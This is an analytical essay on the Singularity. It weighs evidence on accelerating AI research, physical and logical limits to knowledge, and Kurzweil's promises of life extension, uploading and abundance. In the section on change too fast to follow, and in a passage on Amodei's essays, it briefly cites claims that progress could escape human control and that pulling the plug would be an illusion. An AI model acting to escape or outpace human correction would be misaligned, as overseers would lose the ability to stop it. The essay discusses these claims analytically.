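In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues tried to put all of this into one number. They ask whether progress would keep speeding up if the supply of researchers and computers stopped growing. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI helping to build better AI. A note by two of them for METR (2026) explains that some people use the term for any feedback, while others keep it for growth faster than exponential or for AI that improves itself without people.

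They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines many tests into one scale. It comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. The calculation has three parts:

1. Methods improve by about the same percentage as research effort. In recent years both have roughly tripled annually, so the ratio is 1.
2. Multiplying effective computing power by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. Better methods should count in the same way as more computing.
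3. One extra point therefore has to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, to lead to another point.

To estimate the actual figure, they start from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said its AI made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% needed.

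On these figures, each point eventually leads to a little over half a point more, which leads to about a third of a point, and so on. An improvement from outside the loop grows to about 2.3 times its original size before the further gains die out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar measure, a "reproduction number" like the one for epidemics. When this number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one.

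The 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the survey overstated the gain, and labour is only one part of research. Surveys of this kind are also weak evidence. In May, a review by METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed.

But the 15% is also uncertain. By one estimate in the same paper, methods improve tenfold each year, not threefold. If research effort still triples, the ratio becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. However, with the spread of coding agents, effort is now growing faster than threefold, which raises the threshold. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the benefit per point has been rising. METR's note calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration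 can't be ruled out.

### Whether doubling times are shrinking

If the feedback were strong enough to make the curve vertical, doubling times would keep getting shorter. A single drop in the doubling time is not enough, because growth would then be faster but still exponential.

METR's "time horizon" is the measure people cite most. METR times people on software tasks, then estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the results for several well-known models, from which the doubling times can be calculated.

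| Models | Change in time horizon | Months between releases | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 4 to 40 minutes | 21 | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 8 | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 to 12 hours | 6 | 3.0 months |

This is the pattern a hyperbola would produce, but the last row is very uncertain. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. The last doubling time would be about eight months at 5 hours and about six weeks at 66. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. Claude Mythos Preview later reached about 16 hours, near the top of what the tasks can measure, so the chart is now least reliable for the most capable models, which matter most for judging whether progress is accelerating.

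The 50% standard is also generous. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, in The Decoder, reports that the model's time horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks cover only software development.

Even a vertical asymptote in this measure would not mean infinite ability. A system that completed half the tasks at every length would have an infinite time horizon, and to do that it would only need to keep working without losing track of the task.

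Broader measures give some support for acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before they answer. One new technique could easily cause a single increase in speed, so this is only weak evidence of a hyperbola.

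The capability index has risen fairly steadily since then. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. If a five-point gain doubles the time horizon at 80% success, as it roughly has in the past, these rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. The difference is small, and the two versions may not cover the same models.

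The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, looked at unreleased models and interviewed employees, and published their findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, which is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's own version of the index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8.

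The evidence looked weaker in May, when Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that the strong result for Mythos might come from an unusually large increase in training computing power. METR is now confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. This is much closer to the evidence the argument requires than another high test score would be.

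The size of the effect is still unclear. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives speedup factors from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also saw problems with the comparison, because the tests cover work that is easy to check and progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treats this as very weak evidence.

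Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explaining that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. METR saw no serious bottleneck for the next twelve months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

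In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the report as a sign that, on a simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He notes that the acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. But the report compares only two periods, so it shows only one change in speed. METR would need to find another such increase, and preferably several, to see whether the doubling time keeps shrinking.

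OpenAI's figures have a similar limitation. Its agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%). So the length of task they can manage at a given success rate probably more than doubled in seven months, but two dates give only one doubling time. In the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than the growth in its measures of agent use, because research has many other bottlenecks. The figures since then fit that expectation, as agent time grew elevenfold in five months while the index rose at nearly its old rate.

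In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses the same data to argue against the forecasts. He estimates that AI can handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Estimates based on the capability index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. His OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for impossible or unclear tasks and faulty tools.

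A gap of this size doesn't by itself count against a vertical curve, since any fixed fraction of the benchmark figure would become infinite on the same date. Naam's evidence that the gap is widening is more damaging. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. This covers only a few months at one company, and the mix of tasks may have changed. He also mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

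Steady doubling times can't rule out an explosion either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that the feedback can pass its threshold before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid while the feedback is still below it. Even rough estimates of the feedback's strength are therefore useful.

All these measures track AI, and scientific progress as a whole could behave differently. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely at first in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, while messier fields lag. The mathematics that OpenAI released in October fits this expectation. A computer can check a proof in Lean without waiting for real-world results, but researchers have to follow patients for ten years to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over that period.

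## Whether knowledge could become infinite

If machines that do research made growth hyperbolic, the equation would give an infinite amount of knowledge at a finite date. Some writers, such as the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, take this almost literally. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, he expects the speed of innovation to become infinite around 2040, "at least for all practical purposes", though he puts little weight on the date. He concludes that an infinite amount of knowledge would then appear in a finite time. Infinite speed alone doesn't imply infinite knowledge, because a curve can turn vertical at a finite height, but on the simple hyperbola both become infinite.

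"Infinite knowledge" could mean having an unlimited stock of stored results, knowing every truth, or change too fast for people to follow. An infinite stock of results could still lack most truths, just as the infinite list of even numbers leaves out every odd number. Change could also be too fast to follow while the stock stayed finite, which is perhaps all that "for all practical purposes" means.

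### An unlimited stock of results

Every stored result takes up space in something, such as a notebook, a brain or a chip. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on how much any object can hold. Bekenstein (2008), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, states the limit for entropy, which measures how many different states an object could be in. Converted into bits, it is

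I ≤ 2πER/(ħc·ln 2)

I is the number of bits, E is the object's total energy, including its mass, and R is the radius of a sphere that encloses it. The speed of light, c, and the reduced Planck constant, ħ, are fixed. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the limit is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Storing an infinite number of bits would require infinite energy or infinite space.

Bekenstein argued that if an object held more than this, dropping it into a black hole could reduce the total entropy of the world, which the laws of thermodynamics forbid. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) still calls the limit a conjecture, and notes that it fails under some definitions of the object. In one supposed counterexample, the physicist Don Page imagined a sphere divided into n metal shells, with one particle of light in any of 3n states. Adding shells adds states without giving the particle more energy,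 so with enough shells its entropy seems to exceed the limit. Bekenstein replied that the shells have mass too, and the energy of that mass raises the limit. With a hundred shells, the limit is at least 200 million, while the particle's entropy is 5.7.

He says that nobody now disputes the limit for complete, isolated objects with weak gravity, though it may not hold for large pieces of the universe. A looser limit, the holographic bound, depends only on surface area and covers all isolated objects. Under this bound, the one-litre sphere could hold at most about 7 × 10⁶⁷ bits, which is far more but still finite.

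The speed of computing also has a limit. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculates that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, because the less time an operation takes, the more energy it needs. To use all its memory, about 2 × 10³¹ bits by his estimate, the computer would have to turn its matter into radiation as hot as a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting even one error in every ten billion operations would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun.

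Erasing a bit also takes a minimum amount of energy, proportional to temperature. Other operations can in principle use no energy, as long as the computer never discards information. But a computer that keeps adding results without erasing any will eventually fill its memory, so even then it couldn't store unlimited knowledge.

The speed of light limits how fast knowledge can spread. Heylighen estimates that the amount of information people can send over long distances each second has grown about 100 billion times in 200 years, from 0.03 bits by courier to billions by optical fibre. But the delay before a message arrives can't fall much further, because light in a fibre already travels at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space. A growing civilisation also can't escape the storage limits by collecting more matter. In any finite time it can only reach matter within a finite distance,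 so its stock of knowledge is finite at every date.

Even an infinite future might not allow infinite knowledge. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, most of its matter will stay out of reach forever. Krauss and Starkman estimate in *Universal Limits on Computation* that one civilisation could collect at most 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. The acceleration also keeps everything at least about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, which sets a minimum energy for processing each bit. Dividing the available energy by that minimum gives a limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits processed over the entire future.

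Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, can't last more than 600 years, the time needed for 399 doublings of 18 months each, starting from a single bit. Lloyd's deliberately high estimate in *Computational capacity of the universe* is that all the computers in history had performed about 2 × 10³¹ operations by 2001. If the doubling starts from that total instead, about 440 years remain. Both figures assume that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

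Physicists have looked for ways around such limits. Freeman Dyson suggested that life could think forever on a finite store of energy by using, say, half of what remained in each waking period and hibernating in between. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) describes Krauss and Starkman's reply that advanced thinking will need to erase information, which uses energy. It also discusses the Omega Point theory, which comes closest to a literal Singularity. In this theory, the universe collapses, and an unlimited number of computing steps fit into the finite time before the end. But astronomers observe that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and even in the theory, the total becomes infinite only at the end of the universe.

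Culpepper argues that progress has no physical limit because imagination has none. He notes that one territory has an unlimited number of possible maps. That is true, but people can draw and keep only a finite number. Imagination is also limited if it depends on the brain. Under Bekenstein's limit, a 1.5-kilogram brain can hold no more than about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits, so it has an enormous but finite number of distinguishable states.

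### Possession of every truth

You can sometimes store a method for finding answers instead of the answers themselves. A pocket calculator can add any two numbers that fit on its display without storing a list of sums. So knowing every truth might mean having a method that can answer any question. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no such method exists, even for a computer with unlimited memory and time.

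He showed this for questions about whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program called H could always give the right answer. You could then write another program, D, which reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. D runs forever if the result is yes and stops if it is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H predicts D will do. This makes H wrong, so no program can always correctly predict whether other programs will stop.

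This also limits what can be proved. Suppose that a fixed list of axioms led only to true statements and was enough to prove, for every program, either that it stops or that it doesn't. A computer could then find out whether any given program stops by going through all the proofs until it reached the one about that program. Turing's result rules this out, so for any fixed list of axioms that leads only to true statements, some true statements have no proof. Kurt Gödel had found a similar result in 1931. In its modern form, it is that any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list, and that includes basic arithmetic, leaves some statement about whole numbers that can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms.

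These results show that no single fixed method can settle every question in mathematics. They don't put any particular question permanently out of reach, since a different set of axioms may settle it. Mathematicians can also add an unprovable statement as a new axiom. The larger set will have unprovable statements of its own, so they can repeat the process indefinitely. Gödel's theorem is therefore, if anything, a reason to think mathematics will never run out of questions.

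Neither result limits how fast knowledge grows or bears on whether people can cure a disease. The results give people an advantage over machines only if people can do something that no step-by-step method can. Roger Penrose has argued that people can, but few logicians accept his argument. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) lists "The Criticism from the Church-Turing Thesis" among the objections to be answered. The thesis is that Turing's machines can carry out any step-by-step method. If Kurzweil means only that progress will be extremely fast, he doesn't need to overcome Turing's result, because a machine could transform science without being able to answer every question.

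### A year-long experiment

Physical limits are so remote that something more ordinary would almost certainly slow progress first. On a simple hyperbola that starts at 1 and becomes infinite in year 50, each doubling takes half the time left. If every doubling depended on a year-long experiment that nobody could design until the previous doubling was complete, progress would fall behind the curve at the sixth doubling, which would have to happen in about nine months.

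With two years left, a doubling takes exactly one year. The next would have to take six months, which is too short for the experiment. So the curve must leave the hyperbola about two years before its date, in year 48. By then progress has multiplied by 50/2, or 25, since year 0, which is a large but finite increase.

The same calculation works for other experiments.

| Length of each experiment | When the curve leaves the hyperbola | Progress since year 0 has multiplied by |
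|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20 years before the date | 2.5 |
| 1 year | 2 years before | 25 |
| 1 day | 2 days before | 9,100 |
| 1 second | 2 seconds before | 790 million |

Even if each doubling took only one step on Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, progress would have multiplied by about 8 × 10²⁷, which is still finite. Any minimum time for a doubling, however short, removes the vertical asymptote.

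It is less certain whether real research has such a minimum. Researchers can run many experiments at once, start some before they know which results they will need, and replace others with simulations. A single unavoidable experiment would only delay progress by a year. The curve would stay off the hyperbola permanently only if research kept requiring new experiments, each dependent on the results of the last. This seems likely in medicine and much less likely in mathematics. In AI research, a shortage of chips could have a similar effect.

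### The reply that a finite rise is enough

Defenders of the Singularity can accept all of this. In his 2006 reply to Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil wrote that "discussions of infinity are not relevant". He compared the Singularity to a black hole's event horizon, where densities are large but not infinite and it is difficult to see what lies beyond.

The year-long experiment supports him on this point. If progress doubles every year from year 48 onwards, it reaches 100 times its starting level in year 50 and about 100,000 times in year 60. If the measure tracked anything that mattered to people, this growth would transform their lives, and they would not care that the curve had no vertical asymptote.

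Physical limits alone are no reason to expect such a rise to stop within decades. Lloyd put the memory of an ordinary laptop in about 2000 at 10¹⁰ bits, about 70 doublings below his estimate of the maximum. At one doubling every two years, reaching that maximum would take 140 years. He warns that nothing guarantees this growth, since Moore's law is "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature".

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil imagines scientists who are a million times more intelligent than people and think a million times faster, and says they would make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is about 114 years, so the extra speed alone accounts for his figure. But this assumes that research consists entirely of thinking. A year-long experiment would still take a year, which would seem like a million years to these scientists.

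The reply is a good one, but it gives up the calculable date. The equation of a hyperbola gives a date when the curve becomes infinite, though that date may be unreliable in practice, whereas a steep finite curve gives one only if someone decides how much progress counts as a Singularity. An exponential, for example, has no point where it suddenly turns steep that could supply the date. A logistic curve with a high enough ceiling would also fit the claim, so the claim no longer depends on acceleration continuing forever. This makes it more plausible, but also harder to test, because a defender can always say that the steep part has yet to come.

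In Kurzweil's usage, "singularity" doesn't have its mathematical meaning, which requires something to become infinite. The comparison with a black hole doesn't restore that meaning, because physicists use "singularity" for the centre of a black hole and "event horizon" for the boundary around it. "Horizon" would be a more accurate name for what Kurzweil describes, and it would also fit Vinge's idea of a limit to prediction. But Kurzweil thinks people can still draw conclusions about what lies beyond the horizon, so his limit is less strict than Vinge's.

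### Too fast for whom

Whether change is too fast to follow depends on how fast progress is and how fast the observer can keep up. A quicker observer might find the same progress easy to follow. A vertical asymptote, however, stays at the same date whoever is watching.

Kurzweil more or less accepts this. He thinks growth only looks infinite to people who can't keep up with it, and he expects those who merge with their technology to keep up. On his account, an enhanced person and an unenhanced person could live through the same year, and only the unenhanced one would experience a Singularity.

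Science long ago became too fast for any one reader to follow. At the 2022 rate, a new journal article appears every 11 seconds. Science continued because millions of researchers each followed a small part of it. The Yang–Mills proof may mark a further stage, since the committee accepted a computer-checked proof without claiming to understand it fully. A profession can therefore keep up with progress that is too fast for one person, and with machines it can manage progress that would otherwise be too fast for it.

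The third meaning therefore depends on the observers of progress as well as on progress itself, and it has no single date. But if people can't follow what machines are doing, they may not be able to correct or stop them in time. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that progress would "literally get out of our control", and called the idea that people could still pull the plug an illusion. Progress would only have to outpace the people supposed to be in charge of it for this to happen.

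## The promises attached to the Singularity

The best-known promises of the Singularity are an end to ageing, the copying of minds into computers, material plenty and a merger of people with machines. Most of what people hope for requires very fast progress, but not infinite progress. Each of these promises also depends on something that speed can't guarantee, such as whether biology allows it or whether a philosophical question has a particular answer.

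### The end of ageing

*Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible*, an extract from Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, describes four "bridges" to a very long life. The first is diet, supplements and healthy habits. The second, in the 2020s, is new drugs found by AI. The third, in the 2030s, is robots small enough to repair single cells, which are meant to defeat ageing. The fourth, in the 2040s, is a digital backup of the mind. Each bridge is supposed to keep people alive until the next is ready.

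He calls the turning point "longevity escape velocity". The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey had used the phrase "escape velocity" twenty years earlier, in *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004), which responded to a debate about life extension. The biologist David Sinclair expected medicine to extend life by only about 30%. De Grey agreed with Sinclair's opponent, the bioethicist Leon Kass, that a modest success would lead to much larger ones.

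The idea is easiest to see with numbers. In a 2024 talk quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025), Kurzweil said that each year "you lose a year, you get back four months" from scientific progress. Suppose you have L years left, and research gives back a fraction g of every year you live. Your remaining time then shrinks by 1 − g each year, so you live for another

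T = L/(1 − g)

years. With 20 years left and four months back per year, you live for 30. With eight months back you live for 60, and with eleven months for 240. As g approaches 1, T grows without limit. This promise therefore does contain a vertical asymptote, although it is in a person's lifespan and not in the progress of science.

Kurzweil has moved the date by which he expects diligent people to get back a full year. The critical chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying in March 2024 that this would happen by 2029. In a March 2025 speech transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he put it at 2032, and he still gave that year in July 2026, according to Ynetnews' *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*. The chapter also recalls his 2009 claim that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024.

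*Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports that life expectancy at birth rose by 0.6 years in 2024, or about seven months, to 79.0. This at first looks better than he claimed, but a government statistician quoted in KIOS's *U.S. life expectancy hits a new high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to fewer deaths from COVID-19 and drug overdoses. Life expectancy had been 78.8 in 2019, so the gain over five years was only about two months. People aged 65, who have more at stake in a cure for ageing, gained 0.2 years in 2024.

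Tsai (2026), in *Provisional Data*, reports that the death rate fell 4.6% from 2024 to 2025, to the lowest on record. McPhillips (2026), in *US life expectancy on track to reach record high*, reports that life expectancy probably also reached a record high in 2025, and that falling overdose deaths probably played a large part again.

Death rates among older Americans fell in 2024, but by much less than would be needed to keep a person's risk of death from rising with age. That year, 1,773 of every 100,000 Americans aged 65–74 died, and 4,264 of every 100,000 aged 75–84. The risk of death at these ages therefore rises by about 9% with each birthday. To cancel that rise, death rates at every age would have to fall by more than 8% every year. In 2024 they fell by about 2% in both groups.

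These are averages, and Kurzweil's claim is about people who take the most care of their health. Nobody publishes life tables for them, but the longest-lived countries are a rough substitute. 24tv.ua's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* describes a 2024 study by the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, which found that life expectancy in eight such countries and Hong Kong rose by an average of 6.5 years between 1990 and 2019. That is under three months a year, and the gains mostly slowed over the period. Olshansky, who compares escape velocity to voodoo, thinks radical life extension is unlikely this century unless researchers learn to slow ageing itself, because people who avoid one disease of old age soon develop another.

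Kurzweil agrees that gains in life expectancy have slowed. By his figures, Americans gained ten years between 1880 and 1900 but only two between 1980 and 2000. He blames hit-or-miss research, and expects progress to speed up as medicine becomes an information technology. His main example is the price of reading a person's genome, which fell from about $50 million in 2003 to as little as $399 in early 2023. That 125,000-fold drop was exponential, but American life expectancy rose by only about a year over the same period. Cheaper information about the body evidently doesn't lengthen life at anything like the same rate.

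The forecast depends most on replacing slow trials. Kurzweil (2024), in *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how*, expects simulations to supply some of the key evidence on new drugs in hours instead of years by the end of the 2020s. That could work well for a drug's effect on one protein, but for ageing, researchers would have to check the simulation against people who had taken the treatment and grown old. For a treatment that promises twenty extra years, this check would take much longer than the year-long experiment that keeps progress from following a hyperbola.

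Kurzweil accepts that people who didn't age would still die of accidents and infections. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) highlights his claim that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born. If people kept the 2024 death rate of Americans aged 25–34 for ever, about three in ten would live that long. So the claim is not absurd if someone finds a way to stop ageing soon, but death rates show little sign of that.

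### Copying a mind into a computer

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described how a person might move into a computer, a process he called "transmigration". In *“The Singularity is near!” Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism* (2021), Krüger regards him as the first scientist to set out how this kind of immortality might be technically possible.

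In Moravec's account, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who stays awake. It scans a thin layer of the brain and writes a program that imitates that layer. The patient can press a button to switch between the layer and the program. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. At the end the skull is empty and the program runs in a computer, which the surgeon connects to a new body. Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to match the power of a human brain by about 2030.

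Uploading a mind takes more than computing power. The scan has to capture everything that matters, and the program has to be conscious as well as behave correctly. The patient also has to survive the change, which depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Moravec thought a person was a pattern, the process going on in the head and body, and would survive as long as that pattern was preserved.

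The difficulty is that a pattern can exist twice. Suppose the surgeon scans every layer but removes nothing. The patient goes home, and the program runs in the computer with the same memories. They are now two people, so they can't both be the one who came in. Most people would say the patient is the one who went home. But then it's hard to see why destroying the brain would have turned the program into the patient.

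One reply, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that strict identity matters less than people think. If someone in the future has your memories, character and plans, and has them because you did, that may be about as good as survival. This is a respectable view, but no experiment could settle it, because the copy would remember being the patient and report that the transfer had worked whether or not anyone had survived.

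Kurzweil is less consistent than Moravec about whether a copy of a person would be that person. In one extract from his 2024 book, he writes that the core of a person's identity is an arrangement of information, but in the other he says that whether a restored copy would be you is a philosophical question people will have to grapple with. He also hopes to recreate his father, who died in 1970, from DNA, fifty boxes of belongings and other people's memories. Even on Moravec's view, the result wouldn't be his father, because letters and bills don't contain the pattern of a brain.

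The scan is also a long way off. Biologists published the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986 and of a fruit fly's roughly 139,000 in 2024. A human brain has about 86 billion. If the largest complete map kept growing at that pace, it would reach the human brain a little after 2100, not in the 2040s. Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, and AI could greatly speed up the work. But a wiring map also leaves out much of the brain's chemistry, and nobody knows how much of that chemistry a copy would need.

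### Material abundance

Kurzweil argues in the March 2025 speech that energy and goods will become plentiful. The Earth receives about 10,000 times as much energy from the Sun as people need, and the price of solar cells per watt has fallen by 99.7% since 1975. He adds that the value of products such as houses and clothes will come mostly from the information they contain. By his figures, the price of information technology halves every year, so everything else should become cheap too.

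His own example shows a slower decline. A fall of 99.7% over fifty years is about 11% a year, and at 50% a year the same fall would have taken less than nine years. Solar cells are also among the best cases, because factories make them in huge numbers to the same design.

For houses, the claim about information matters more than the rate. Suppose design and planning make up a fifth of the price of a house. If AI did both for free, the house would still cost four-fifths as much. Robots might later cut the cost of building it, but they could not make more land in the middle of a popular city.

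Whether everyone has plenty also depends on who owns the machines. Kurzweil answers that mobile phones were once expensive and worked poorly, and that billions of people now have good ones. This is fair evidence about goods that benefit from better chips, but weaker evidence about land or nursing. Faster research doesn't determine how people share what the machines produce.

### Merging with machines

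Kurzweil sees the Singularity above all as a merger of people and machines. When an interviewer asked him in October 2024 whether self-improving AI would cause a sudden explosion of intelligence, he said no and predicted exponential growth. He expects human-level AI in 2029 but puts the Singularity in 2045, because people must first merge with the machines.

MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports his prediction that in the 2030s, robots the size of molecules will enter the brain through its smallest blood vessels and connect it to the cloud. He expects this to expand human intelligence a millionfold by 2045, though his earlier figure was a billionfold. The robots would have to get in safely, find power, and exchange information with the brain in a form it can use. Merging with machines this way also requires the same assumption about identity as mind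 copying. If a person's intelligence grew a millionfold, nearly all of it would be machine, and someone would have to explain why the result was still that person.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann used brain interfaces as an example of how such forecasts go wrong. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he first denies that progress has accelerated. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80% in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen mainly the information age and the contraceptive pill. He attributes the steep rise in productivity since 1750 to the spread of capitalism, which he thinks people shouldn't confuse with technical progress.

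This is the weakest part of Nordmann's case. It rests on a short list of inventions, and one reader replied with a much longer list from the years since 1957. Nordmann also wrote that deaths from cancer continued "practically unabated", but the age-adjusted American cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991. The same reader pointed out that the Singularity depends on whether people can build a machine that improves itself, not on whether progress has accelerated in the past.

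His second argument is better. Moore's law held partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it. Believers in the Singularity assume it will continue indefinitely, and they apply the same curve to biology and the study of the mind, where nobody has such a plan. In 2002, he writes, people could send a computer 2 bits a minute with their brains, and four years later they could send 40 bits a minute, or five letters. If that continues, the argument goes, communication by brain will be as fast as speech by 2020. He jokes that soon afterwards the computer will transmit our thoughts before we think them.

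Nordmann doesn't say who made this forecast, and the date doesn't follow from his figures. Speech runs at about 150 words a minute. A straight line through the two measurements gives only about four words a minute in 2020. An exponential curve through them passes the speed of speech in 2012 and reaches about 36,000 words a minute in 2020. Doubling every two years from 2006, the pace of Moore's law, does give 2020. If the date came from that calculation, it is a good example of what he was complaining about.

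He thought the forecast ignored a critical limit, the great concentration a person needs to send each bit. To remove that limit, researchers would need to know much more about how particular thoughts correspond to events in the brain. This table shows what happened, counting every five letters as one word.

| Year | Method | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Nordmann's first figure | 0.05 |
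| 2006 | Nordmann's second figure | 1 |
| 2021 | Implant that reads imagined handwriting | 18 |
| 2023 | Implants that read attempted speech | 62 and 78 |
| 2025 | Speech implant in everyday use at home | 56 |

A good part of the forecast came true within a few years after its date. The fastest implants work at about half the speed of ordinary speech, and users no longer have to pick out letters one by one. The 2023 systems got about 25% of words wrong with a large vocabulary, while a system that Nicholas Card and colleagues described in 2024 got less than 3% wrong. The 2025 figure comes from the man who used that 2024 system, who is paralysed and had used his implant for nearly two years.

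Nordmann was therefore right about the extrapolation but too pessimistic about the limit. Researchers got around it without a theory of thought, by reading the signals that the brain sends to the muscles of the hand or mouth. Their success gives Kurzweil only limited support, because such an implant picks up what someone is trying to say and sends nothing back. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues came closer to reading thoughts when they decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. But all of these implants require brain surgery, and in January 2026 Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, had 21 people in its trials.

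Nordmann had a similar objection to forecasts about medical tests. A chip that takes more measurements from a drop of blood doesn't help doctors interpret them, and doctors already had more data than they could use. He thought such forecasts survived because large projects combine many fields, so each expert has to take the others' claims on trust. He also worried that the forecasts distract from the problems existing technology causes.

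### Promises with limits

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is better than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He thought this could arrive as early as 2026, and he expected it to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

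Amodei rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world in seconds or days. Experiments take time, data can be scarce, some systems are too complex to predict, and laws and habits slow people down. Economists point to much the same bottlenecks, and he tries to account for them when estimating progress. He leaves out mind copying, which he considers possible in principle but unlikely within the ten years he considers.

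Some of his promises are still very large. He expects cures for most diseases and suggests the human lifespan could double to about 150, on the grounds that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. This argument is weak because much of the earlier gain came from saving children. If no American died before 65 and death rates after that stayed as they were in 2024, life expectancy would be only about 85. The other 65 years would have to come from slowing or reversing aging, which medicine has barely begun to do.

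In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), Amodei keeps the hopes of his earlier essay but writes mainly about the dangers of AI that escapes control, helps people make weapons or lets a few of them seize power. He also warns of a shock to employment. The benefits in the first essay now depend on getting through a dangerous period. It's too early to test his forecast for biology, because the five to ten years begin only when the AI he describes exists.

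Sam Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025) says that "the takeoff has started" but that it will feel manageable to the people living through it. Altman predicted that systems able to find new insights would arrive in 2026, and robots able to do real-world tasks in 2027. He expected intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, while people would still love their families and swim in lakes. The first prediction has held up well, at least in mathematics, where his company's models have settled open problems. The second is still undecided.

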